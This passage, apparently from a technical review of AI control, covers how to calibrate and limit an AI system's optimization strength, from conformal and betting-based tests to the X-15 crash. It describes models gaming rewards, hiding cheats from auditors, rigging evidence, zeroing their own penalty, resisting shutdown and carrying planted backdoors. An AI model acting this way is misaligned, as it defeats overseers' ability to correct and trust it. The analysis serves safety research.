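Dividing by ψ raises every probability, so an action can become up to b/ψ times as likely as under the safe policy. This limit, rather than the cap b, corresponds to a quantilizer's 1/q. In the example, b = 2 and ψ = 0.6, so the limit is 3.3, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.3. If that quantilizer ranked the actions in the same order as the optimized policy's ratios, it would also skip the checks 3.3% of the time. But it would never tidy the code, and it would depart from the safe policy by 0.84 nats instead of 0.61.

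The larger difference is in how the two methods use evidence. Taylor's bound assumes that all the harm could lie among the actions the system favours most, while Conformal Policy Control uses records of which actions did harm. Suppose skipping the checks were harmless but one in 50 attempts to tidy the code caused a failure. The safe policy would still fail 1% of the time, so Taylor's bound would still require q to be at least 0.2 for a 5% tolerance. The optimized policy would fail only 0.1% of the time because it rarely tidies. With 1,000 records, Conformal Policy Control would estimate the optimized policy's failure rate at 2.1%, which is within the tolerance, and remove the cap entirely.

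### Results in experiments

Prinster and colleagues first tested the method on active learning, in which a program chooses which data to learn from next, using data on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical care use. The program favored records with uncertain predictions, and the researchers made unusual records more likely to break a constraint and so count as infeasible. With a 20% tolerance, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the controlled program's predictions were more accurate than the uncontrolled program's, perhaps because infeasible records had noisier labels.

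The second test imitated protein design. A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, some of which were infeasible because they broke hidden rules. Without control, the share of infeasible strings rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training towards higher scores. The method kept this share near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% produced slightly better strings than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible strings.

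This improvement does not show that caution has no downside when failures are serious. An infeasible string in this test only wasted an evaluation, and a tolerance of 60% is far too loose for an agent that can delete other people's files.

In a third test, a standard search method had to find the highest point of a surface while avoiding infeasible regions. Without the cap, its failure rate exceeded the 40% tolerance at all three levels of randomness the researchers tried. With the cap, the rate stayed well below 40%, and the method found equally good or better points. This supports the main practical claim, that an operator can state an acceptable failure rate directly instead of finding a penalty by trial and error.

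### Harm the guarantee does not cover

The method can control only recorded harm. If auditors miss a kind of damage, it counts as zero, and the program may raise b until that damage is common. Reviewing the safe policy's records more closely helps only if they already contain examples of the damage.

The method also requires an upper bound on harm, and a high bound makes it very cautious. As with the rule based on counting trials, guarding against rare disasters takes an impractical amount of evidence. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as an ordinary failure and the tolerance is 0.01, even the safe policy needs about 100 million clean records to pass.

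The guarantee also does not apply to each decision separately. If 5% of an agent's jobs involve a payment system, the agent could fail at all of them and still meet a 5% tolerance overall, provided it never failed elsewhere. An operator who wants protection for the payment system must calibrate b separately on records of that work. Prinster and colleagues add that recalibration may be necessary if the mix of requests changes.

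### Why repeated checks need a different test

An operator who keeps collecting evidence will want to test it more than once. The 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement put the chance of at least one bad release over k rounds at no more than twice the error rate of a single test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected that limit to k times the single-test rate, so ten rounds at a 5% error rate could carry a risk of up to 50%.

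The same problem arises when an operator repeats a test on a growing set of records. Suppose an agent fails in exactly 1% of runs but must show that its failure rate is below 1%. If the test requires 300 clean runs, the agent has a 5% chance of passing. If it doesn't pass, the operator might continue to 474 runs and allow one failure, then to 630 and allow two, then to 775 and allow three. Each test alone has a 5% error rate, but the agent has an 11% chance of passing at least one. With unlimited checks, it is certain to pass eventually.

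*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes a remedy that works no matter how often the operator checks or when they stop. It measures evidence by betting against a hypothesis. The bet is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that it is false (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026).

The hypothesis is that this agent fails in at least 1% of runs. The bettor starts with 1 unit. Every clean run multiplies the money by 1.0081, and every failure multiplies it by 0.2. The average multiplier is 1 if the true failure rate is exactly 1%, and less than 1 if the rate is higher. Ville's inequality implies that if the hypothesis is true, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The operator can therefore check after every run and approve the agent as soon as the money reaches that amount.

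With these odds, approval takes 373 clean runs, plus about 200 more for each failure. A single test would need 300 clean runs, so being able to keep checking adds 73.

This test would improve on the earlier rule, which permanently stopped halving q after the first cheat. A betting test for the same purpose needs 747 clean decisions, plus about 400 more for each cheat, so a cheat would delay the next step but not prevent it. If one ordinary attempt in a thousand is a cheat, the system would leave imitation after about 1,250 decisions on average.

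### Switching policies when the evidence is strong enough

Betting-based tests also work with reweighted records. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) use them in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* for "gated deployment", where the current policy keeps running while the program uses that policy's records to estimate how well a new one would do. The new policy takes over only when the program can reject the hypothesis that the current one is better. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) develops this idea so that operators can monitor the estimate continuously and switch as soon as they are confident.

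The selection problem returns when there are several new policies. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, divides the permitted error equally among the candidates and drops any whose highest plausible value is below another's lowest plausible value. With a probability the user chooses, this procedure never drops the best candidate, however long it runs. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the best two, so halving that gap requires about four times as much data.

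An operator testing several levels of optimization strength could divide the error in the same way. For six levels and an overall error of 5%, each level would need winnings of 120 units instead of 20, which in the example takes 595 clean runs instead of 373.

Conformal Policy Control does not offer this freedom by itself. Its guarantee applies to a given round, so an operator who recalibrated every day and released the agent only when b was high would again be selecting lucky results.

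### Certifying a policy before release

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, apply a related test to controllers for industrial plants. Their system tests each controller in a simulator, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe operation that are also likely in use. A neural network turns the results into a risk estimate between 0 and 1. The system then adds a safety margin and makes one of three decisions:

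- If the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, it deploys the controller.
- If the estimate alone is above 5%, it rejects the controller.
- Otherwise it abstains, and the plant uses a conventional controller.

The researchers calculate the margin from 500 other controllers whose safety they measured separately. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated scenarios. The error is 1 minus the risk estimate for an unsafe controller and zero for a safe one, and the margin is the 50th largest of the 500 errors. The system therefore cannot deploy any controller if the network gave 50 or more unsafe controllers a risk estimate below 95%.

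The tests used simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. Of the controllers that the system deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The system either deployed or rejected the controller in 88.6% of cases. Without the option to abstain, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4%.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures that at most 10% of all controllers will be both unsafe and deployed. If the system deployed only one controller in five, half of those deployed could be unsafe. The guarantee also requires new controllers to resemble the 500 used for calibration. A company that trained 50 controllers and submitted only the most impressive one would break this condition, because that controller's performance might come from exploiting the simulator.

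All the evidence comes from simulation. When Jang and colleagues changed the operating conditions by 30% from those assumed in calibration, the rate of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with regular recalibration. They recommend first running a new controller in shadow mode, where it makes decisions but does not control the plant.

Betting tests can combine simulation with real evidence. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), the certificate depends on results from the real system, and the designer can choose only how to bet. If the designer uses a simulator only to choose the bets, an inaccurate simulator does not invalidate the certificate. Its bad bets make evidence accumulate more slowly, so the operator needs more real runs before approving the controller.

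## How the evidence can mislead

Audits and tests show how a system behaved at the optimization strength and in the conditions of the time, so they can mislead an operator even if the system has no motive to lower its own caution.

### Failures that appear only at higher strength

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains four forms of Goodhart's law from earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

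| Form | What goes wrong | Example | Best-known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Scores contain errors, and selection favours lucky ones | Picking basketball players by height alone | Discount each score by its reliability |
| Causal | Proxy and true value go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Carrying an umbrella to make it rain | Change the proxy in an experiment and measure the true value |
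| Extremal | Strong selection reaches unusual options, where the two no longer go together | A robot short-circuiting its reward sensor | Quantilize |
| Adversarial | Some agent manipulates the proxy | A model that behaves well only during tests | None that is reliable, though unannounced audits help |

Demski and Garrabrant claim that the four forms appear roughly in the order of the table as optimization increases. The regressional form is the optimizer's curse, which appears with the slightest selection. Designers can measure the shortfall in a modest number of audits and correct it by discounting the scores. Discounting does not correct extremal failures, which may not occur in any of the audited plans.

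*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how true reward changes as optimization increases, gives an example of a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, its curves may not hold for models strong enough to manipulate the proxy, because the models it tested were too weak to do so.

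Weakly optimized behaviour also gives operators little sign of heavy-tailed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that such errors can make over-optimization harmful rather than merely useless.

The claimed order is a rule of thumb, and it can fail when outsiders do the manipulating. For example, anyone who posts fake reviews can distort the rankings of a program that only sorts products by rating. The order fits best when the manipulation comes from the system's own search, because the search must be powerful enough to find it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems exploited bugs in simulators and blind spots in learned models, concludes that typical constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable. A collection like this can't show how common such cases are.

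Raising optimization strength in small, audited steps protects against the first three forms, but not against the adversarial form if the system acts differently once testing is over. Auditors can make this harder by continuing to audit after release and by choosing which decisions to check only after the system has made them.

### Disasters too rare to appear in trials

A system that causes a disaster once in a million decisions has a 99% chance of making 10,000 decisions without one. If an operator thought there was a 10% chance that the system had such a flaw, 10,000 decisions without a disaster should lower that estimate only to 9.9%.

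By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3 million trials without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below one in a million. At 1,000 audited decisions a day, that is more than eight years. A single disaster would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

Larger deployments collect trials faster, but they also create more chances for a disaster. A system that makes a million decisions a day could complete 3 million clean trials in three days, but a disaster rate of one in a million would still mean one disaster a day on average. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster in the coming year is below 5%, an operator needs about 58 years of clean operation at the same volume, whatever that volume is.

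Engineers usually avoid the problem by testing each barrier to a disaster separately. Suppose a harmful command does permanent damage only if it gets past a filter, a permission check and a backup system. If each barrier fails at most 1% of the time, and they fail independently, at most one harmful command in a million does permanent damage. Testers can issue harmful commands in a copy of the system. If each barrier passes about 410 trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that all three failure rates are at most 1%. This takes roughly 1,200 trials in total, while testing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about 3 million.

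The saving depends on the barriers failing independently. If a fault in a shared login service disables all three barriers for one harmful command in 10,000, the true failure rate is at least 100 times the calculated rate, and separate tests of the barriers would probably miss the fault. Testers also need to look for faults the barriers share.

### Why a score cannot confirm itself

More trials do not help if the reward signal used to score them is wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about how rewards go wrong, no agent can do much better than the worst one. For every possible world, they construct a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, while the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so any gain in one is an equal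 loss in the other. For example, a robot that observes rewards both for being in the shower and for baking cakes cannot tell which reward is false.

An agent can lose most of its reward even when errors are rare. A Bayesian agent treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Everitt and colleagues also describe cases where such an agent has a regret of 1 − 1/N per step, even though at most two states are corrupt. Here N is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the agent loses 99% of the reward it could have earned.

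The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. A person might describe the shower as worthless while the robot is in the kitchen, where its sensors work. Suppose that at most k states give false information. The agent can then learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- It can observe the reward from a state that designers know to be safe from corruption.
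- It can observe the reward from more than 2k states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If k is 2 and five states provide information about the shower, at least three are correct and agree. With only four, the vote could split evenly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state provides the only information about its own reward, so one corrupt state is enough to mislead the agent.

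For a coding agent, the equivalent of a safe state is a separate machine that the agent cannot alter, where auditors rerun its work. Rerunning o3's fake kernel there would probably have exposed it, as long as the correct answer was not stored anywhere the code could find it.

Taking a majority vote among sources helps only if the sources fail independently. If five checks read the same log file and the agent corrupts it, all five will be wrong, and the auditors would need at least 11 checks in total for the correct ones to form a majority. Everitt and colleagues note that consistent human misjudgement needs a different analysis, because it does not depend on where the agent is when it receives the judgement.

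The theorem also assumes that the agent can travel between any two states, so no mistake is permanent. The proof has the agent move at random, and its upper limit on the time needed is about 21 billion steps for a problem with 10 states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states. A planned search would need far fewer.

### Gaps in what an imitator has learned

Limits on optimization strength also depend on the base policy, which in practice is often a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit measured from such a model can give little protection in unfamiliar situations.

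Suppose a human expert would never delete the backups, but an imitator trained on too few examples to rule out deletion gives it a probability of 1%. By the usual training measure, the imitator is only 0.01 nats from the expert. A system that always deletes the backups is infinitely far from the expert but 4.6 nats from the imitator, so a generous limit on distance from the imitator would allow it.

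Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simpler patterns more weight. A pattern loses half its initial weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the expert's past actions well.
2. Write a second program that copies the first until some event that has never happened before, and from then on takes whatever actions earn a near-maximal reward.
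3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, by D bits.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight.
5. When it happens, the imitator still gives reward-seeking behaviour a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴰ, so a system can switch to it at a cost of at most about D bits of divergence.

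If D is 20, the switch costs about 14 nats. The system pays this once, however long the plan continues afterwards.

More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, some simple events occur for the first time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A rule that loosened the KL limit in proportion to the amount of imitation data would therefore soon become unsafe. Other measures of distance can be worse. With a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy copies the expert perfectly.

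Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the agent's base policy. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, based on how positive the reply sounded. The agent could depart from the base policy by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

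The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too. Each of its empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and many fit into one conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the conversation was mostly silence, the base policy predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The 10-nat agents did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base policy's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

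When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies made up a similar or larger share of the agent's messages. The average budget per word would have fallen, misleadingly suggesting milder optimization, so operators should track the total.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agents exploited a simple pattern that the imitator had not ruled out, but the theorem requires a pattern that is simple because it maximizes reward, and this one was simple for other reasons. The budgets of 10 and 20 nats (about 14 and 29 bits) were also larger than most evidence from clean trials would justify.

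*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model exploited a flaw in its reward in 42–55% of cases by a strict measure without a KL penalty, but in at most 0.7% with one, even at the smallest of four weights. Some exploitation remained under a prompt labelled "Pro-hack". The result shows that a weak penalty can suppress a particular exploit, but the theorem concerns events the base policy has never encountered.

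Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as the remedy. It keeps several plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The probability left over is its chance of asking for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the backups | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Wait | 8% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
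| Delete the backups | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 15% |

If one of the models matches the expert, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the expert. A KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the expert. The imitator also needs help less often over time, with a probability above 10% on only a finite number of steps. But nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. A set of separately trained models could approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

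*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent wary of new plans by having it believe that a very large loss, −L, is possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. Suppose L is 1,000 and a scheme could earn a reward of 1. An agent that already earns 0.9 refuses if it thinks the chance of the loss is above about 1 in 10,000, while one that earns 0.2 accepts a chance of up to about 1 in 1,250. Good experience therefore makes this agent more cautious about new schemes, whereas most adjustment rules would make it less cautious.

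### Changed conditions and planted evidence

Evidence also goes out of date. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 decisions without a failure, then an update to its tools raises its failure rate to 2%. After 100 more decisions, two of them failures, pooling all the records would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, a tenth of the true figure, while using only the latest 300 decisions would give 2.1%.

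Because conditions change, the usual remedy is to discard old records, but this limits how strongly the system can ever optimize. At a tolerance of 1%, an agent judged only on its latest 300 decisions could never go beyond imitation. The operator must judge how quickly conditions are likely to change, and should discard records immediately after a known change such as a software update.

Relaxing a limit on an agent can change the conditions it works under. People who see it handle small repairs well may start giving it large ones, but its record on small repairs is weak evidence of how well it will handle them. Operators can guard against this by recording the type of work with each audit.

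Other people may also supply misleading evidence on purpose. Under the rule that doubles n after every 500 clean runs, someone could submit 3,000 trivial tasks to raise the coding agent's n from 16 to 1,024, then submit a project with a flaw that only a wide search would exploit. The operator can make this harder by sampling audited tasks across all customers and capping each customer's share. If up to half of the clean records might be planted, the operator needs twice as many. Attackers can also plant failures: if the rule permanently stops raising n after the first cheat, anyone who can provoke a cheat can keep the agent at its current level.

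An attacker could instead tamper with the model, training it to insert a security flaw when a certain phrase appears. Audits may miss such flaws, and Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) note in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that some are provably undetectable from the output alone. They propose comparing several models' probabilities for the same output, reasoning that an output is more likely to be safe if several models could have produced it.

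Suppose an operator has three models and believes that at least two are safe, without knowing which. The program picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and accepts the output with probability

(average of the two lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all three)

The program tries up to R times and declines to answer if it accepts none of the outputs. If the tampered model produces a particular flaw 10% of the time and the others produce it once in 100,000, the program accepts an output with that flaw only about 0.03% of the time. With R = 10, the flaw appears in at most one response in 10,000. If the program answered with a model chosen at random, the flaw would appear in about one in 30.

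With this method, the program may decline most requests, because even safe language models often give very different probabilities to the same long text. The method also does little against prompts that mislead many models in the same way.

### The loss of the X-15

Engineers met similar problems decades ago in controllers that adjust their own gain, which is how strongly a controller responds to an error. The X-15 rocket plane climbed to heights where the air was too thin for its control surfaces to have much effect, then returned to thick air where small movements had large effects. No single gain suited both conditions, so the third X-15 carried the MH-96, a Honeywell system designed to keep the gain automatically near the highest level at which the aircraft remained stable.

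On November 15, 1967, an X-15 rocket plane crashed on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, a motor in a piece of experimental equipment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers did not consider the equipment critical to flight, so they had not required environmental testing of it. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of the systems that damped pitch and roll, while the flight controller on the ground kept assuring him that all was well.

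The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin after three turns, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Accounts differ on how much to blame the controller. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it. But they also find that oscillations caused by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented them if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15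 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving an adaptive flight control system.

A good record was weak evidence here too. After 64 flights without a fatal crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk per flight was still 4.6%. Engineers also knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain, which was a more specific warning. The electrical fault disrupted the aircraft's controls and the data reaching the ground at the same time, and tests of separate parts can miss shared faults like this.

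In 1985, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers could become unstable even when mathematicians had proved them stable. The proofs assumed that the designer's model included everything that affected the system's response. In their best-known example, any feedback gain above zero was safe in the model. But the real system also had a fast response that the model left out, and because of it, any gain above about 17 caused growing oscillations. A small, steady disturbance could push the gain that high because it kept the error from reaching zero, so the adjustment rule kept changing the gain.

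An adjustment rule for an AI system could fail if it raised optimization strength whenever performance fell short of a target. If the shortfall came from noisy scoring or an impossible task, more optimization would not remove it, and the rule would keep raising the strength until the system failed in ways its designers had not modelled.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) reanalyses the flight and proposes a different controller, which combines adaptation with gain scheduling, in which engineers work out suitable gains for different flight conditions in advance. The controller also accounts for the limits on how far control surfaces can move. Other standard remedies are to cap the gain, ignore errors small enough to be noise, and let the gain drift back towards a safe value when nothing justifies keeping it high.

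The last of these would also deal with outdated evidence about an AI system. An operator could lower the optimization strength by one bit every month and require 600 clean audits to restore it. If the audits stopped, a system at ten bits would return to imitation within ten months.

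## Who should set the level: the designer, an overseer or the system

The X-15's controller adjusted its gain badly, but it was not maximizing a score that a higher gain would raise. A system that maximizes a score usually scores higher under a looser limit, so if it can influence the limit, it is likely to loosen it.

### A penalty that the system sets for itself

Suppose a system that maximizes its reward minus a KL penalty may choose the penalty weight, β, as well as its policy. For any policy that departs from the base policy, a smaller β means a smaller penalty and changes nothing else. The best choice is therefore β = 0, which removes the limit. In the earlier example, where one ordinary attempt in a thousand is a cheat and only cheats score, the highest value the system can reach rises as β falls:

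| β | Highest value of the objective | Chance of a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| 0.145 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

The system can end up here just by maximizing its score. Holding β constant does not help if the system can inflate its own rewards, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

A program can adjust β safely if the step that changes β works against the system. The designers choose a target divergence, and the system picks π to make the following quantity as large as possible, while the program picks β to make it as small as possible:

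(average reward under π) − β × (KL − target)

When the divergence is above the target, β rises because a larger β lowers the quantity being minimized. Soft actor-critic's temperature rule has the same structure. The system must not be able to choose the target, because it would make the target as large as possible.

### When a learner gains by steering its evidence

A system that cannot set its own limit may still affect the evidence used to set it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied a similar problem in agents that learn what to value while acting on what they have learned so far. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so chooses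 a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

They call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour changes the goal it can expect to learn. A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that leads to a score of 9 and asking the father would lead to a score of only 1. Yet asking the father would have left the child 1 point better off by either the banker's standard or the doctor's.

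The agent may also avoid learning. In a simulated version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither would stay evenly split between the two goals. The agent went for the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's standard, on which it could have scored 0.9.

The same condition applies to a caution level. A system can gain by steering its evidence if its behaviour changes the level it can expect and it scores higher at some levels than at others. The table above shows that the second part nearly always holds. The first part holds, for example, under the rule that doubles a coding agent's n after 500 clean runs. Suppose the agent cheats in 1% of runs. Its chance of 500 clean runs in a row is 0.7% if it keeps full logs and auditors catch every cheat, but 61% if it keeps sparse logs and they catch one cheat in ten.

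Any rule that rewards good behaviour with more freedom is riggable in this sense, because the agent can also earn a higher n by cheating less, which is what designers want. They have to make it harder for the agent to hide cheating than to avoid it.

A stricter requirement is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends only on facts the agent cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into one of this kind. For example, an agent that pursues whatever goal people write down in an hour could write the goal itself. After the conversion, it pursues the goal people would have written if nobody had switched it on. For a caution level, the equivalent is the level that auditors would have set if the base policy had done the work. Trials of the base policy provide that level, but they take far more data than audits of the system's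 own decisions, which the system can influence.

An agent can still exploit the rule that sets the level even if it can't influence the average level. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if its side loses. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, but it can now earn the point by losing on purpose, which is much easier. A coding agent could do something similar if a rule assigned a high n to half its jobs and the agent could influence which half. It could direct the widest searches to the jobs whose scoring is easiest to fool, without changing the average n.

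Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Letting an overseer adjust the limit at their discretion creates such a process. The overseer can respond to things no designer foresaw, but the system can affect what the overseer sees.

### Why learning weakens the reason to defer

A system might accept a limit because it recognises that people know something it doesn't. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reason is enough. In their model, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is unsure how good a proposed action would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0, so a person who knows the action's value will allow it if that value is positive and switch the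 robot off otherwise.

Suppose the action is to search with a much larger n, and the robot's belief about its value follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Deferring is worth more, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm:

gain from deferring = (chance that the action is harmful) × (average harm when it is)

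| σ | Chance of harm | Average harm | Gain from deferring | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they find the same pattern. A robot that is confident in its own judgement and doubts the person's will act without asking. They give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

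The gain from deferring therefore shrinks as the system learns. Fifteen observations, each with an error standard deviation of 2, would reduce σ from 2 to 0.5. If asking loses 0.05 to delay and staff time, the system asks before those observations but not after them.

If the system's beliefs are right, little is lost, because an action it is that sure about is seldom harmful. The danger is overconfidence. A system that believes σ is 0.5 when the evidence only supports 2 will skip a check worth 0.40 to save 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve this by making it as unsure as possible. They also show that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

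They also mention the limitation that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which favours building systems that are unsure of human preferences.

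Suppose a system thinks people have one of three goals but doesn't know which. If it acted now on a compromise, it would achieve 40% of what is possible. If it let people switch it off, they would achieve 70% by themselves. If it stayed on, watched people until it knew their goal, and then pursued that goal, it would expect to achieve 85%. Uncertainty makes shutdown better than acting now, but a system that expects to learn enough in future still has a reason to resist shutdown today.

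Which side is right depends on whether the true goal is among those the system considers. If it is, the system ends up pursuing what people want, and its reluctance to switch off does little harm. If it isn't, the system becomes confident in a wrong goal and treats people's objections as mistakes. The same applies to a limit on optimization strength. A system that expects to discover that its limit is unnecessary has a reason to avoid the limit now, and it may be wrong about what it will discover.

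### Obedience when the system's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how such mistakes affect a robot that takes orders. The robot estimates what a person values from their past orders, then does whatever that estimate favours, even if the latest order was different. If its model of the person is correct, the ideal version of this robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and it does better if the person sometimes orders the wrong thing. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features that the person cared about, a robot using a simpler estimate was obedient at first and became less so as it learned.

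The results changed when the robot's model was wrong. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a fully obedient robot. A robot whose model left out features the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a fully obedient one.

For example, suppose a coding agent believes that engineers judge plans only by speed, and an engineer picks the second-fastest of three plans because it is the easiest to read. If the engineer wants speed, the fastest plan is best, and if the engineer dislikes speed, the slowest is. The agent's model can't explain the engineer's choice, so the agent treats it as an error.

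Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether each one would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model allows. Nearly every order passes if the model is complete, so when many fail, the model is probably missing features and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

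An operator could use the same idea before giving a system any control over its limit. During a trial period, the system would recommend a level for each job, but the operator's level would stay in force. The operator would look for decisions the system could not explain. This test relies on a particular way of estimating preferences, and Milli and colleagues know of no equivalent for the ideal robot. They expect systems eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but advise designers to err on the side of obedience until then.

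### Removing the limit through a new system

A system can also escape a limit by editing itself or by building another system. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* explains why self-editing is a risk for any design that chooses at random. If a system judges its own design by expected score, a random choice among good options can never score higher on average than the best option. A quantilizer that could rewrite itself on this basis would become a maximizer, just as the system that chose its own β set it to zero.

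The post argues that another kind of agent would want to keep its randomness. *Mild optimization* explains why by imagining an adversary that can make some outcomes very bad, as long as the base policy would still do little harm on average. Suppose there are ten equally likely actions with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the adversary can add an average harm of 0.1 under the base policy. If the system always takes the top action, the adversary can put all the harm there, which makes the harm 1 and the guaranteed value 0. If the system picks at random from the top five, the average harm is at most 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 0.6. A system that takes this possibility seriously has no reason to remove its own limit, but it may loosen the limit if it comes to believe its score is more accurate.

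Building a second system is harder to rule out, because people do it too. Programmers often write scripts that try thousands of settings and keep the best. If one in 50 ordinary jobs includes such a script, and the script tends to raise the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 could write one in every job. Taylor's bound still covers the resulting harm, but only if designers count any harm the scripts do as part of the base policy's harm. A stronger system's script may also search much more widely than the narrow range a person's script usually covers, and earlier records would then be a poor guide to its effects.

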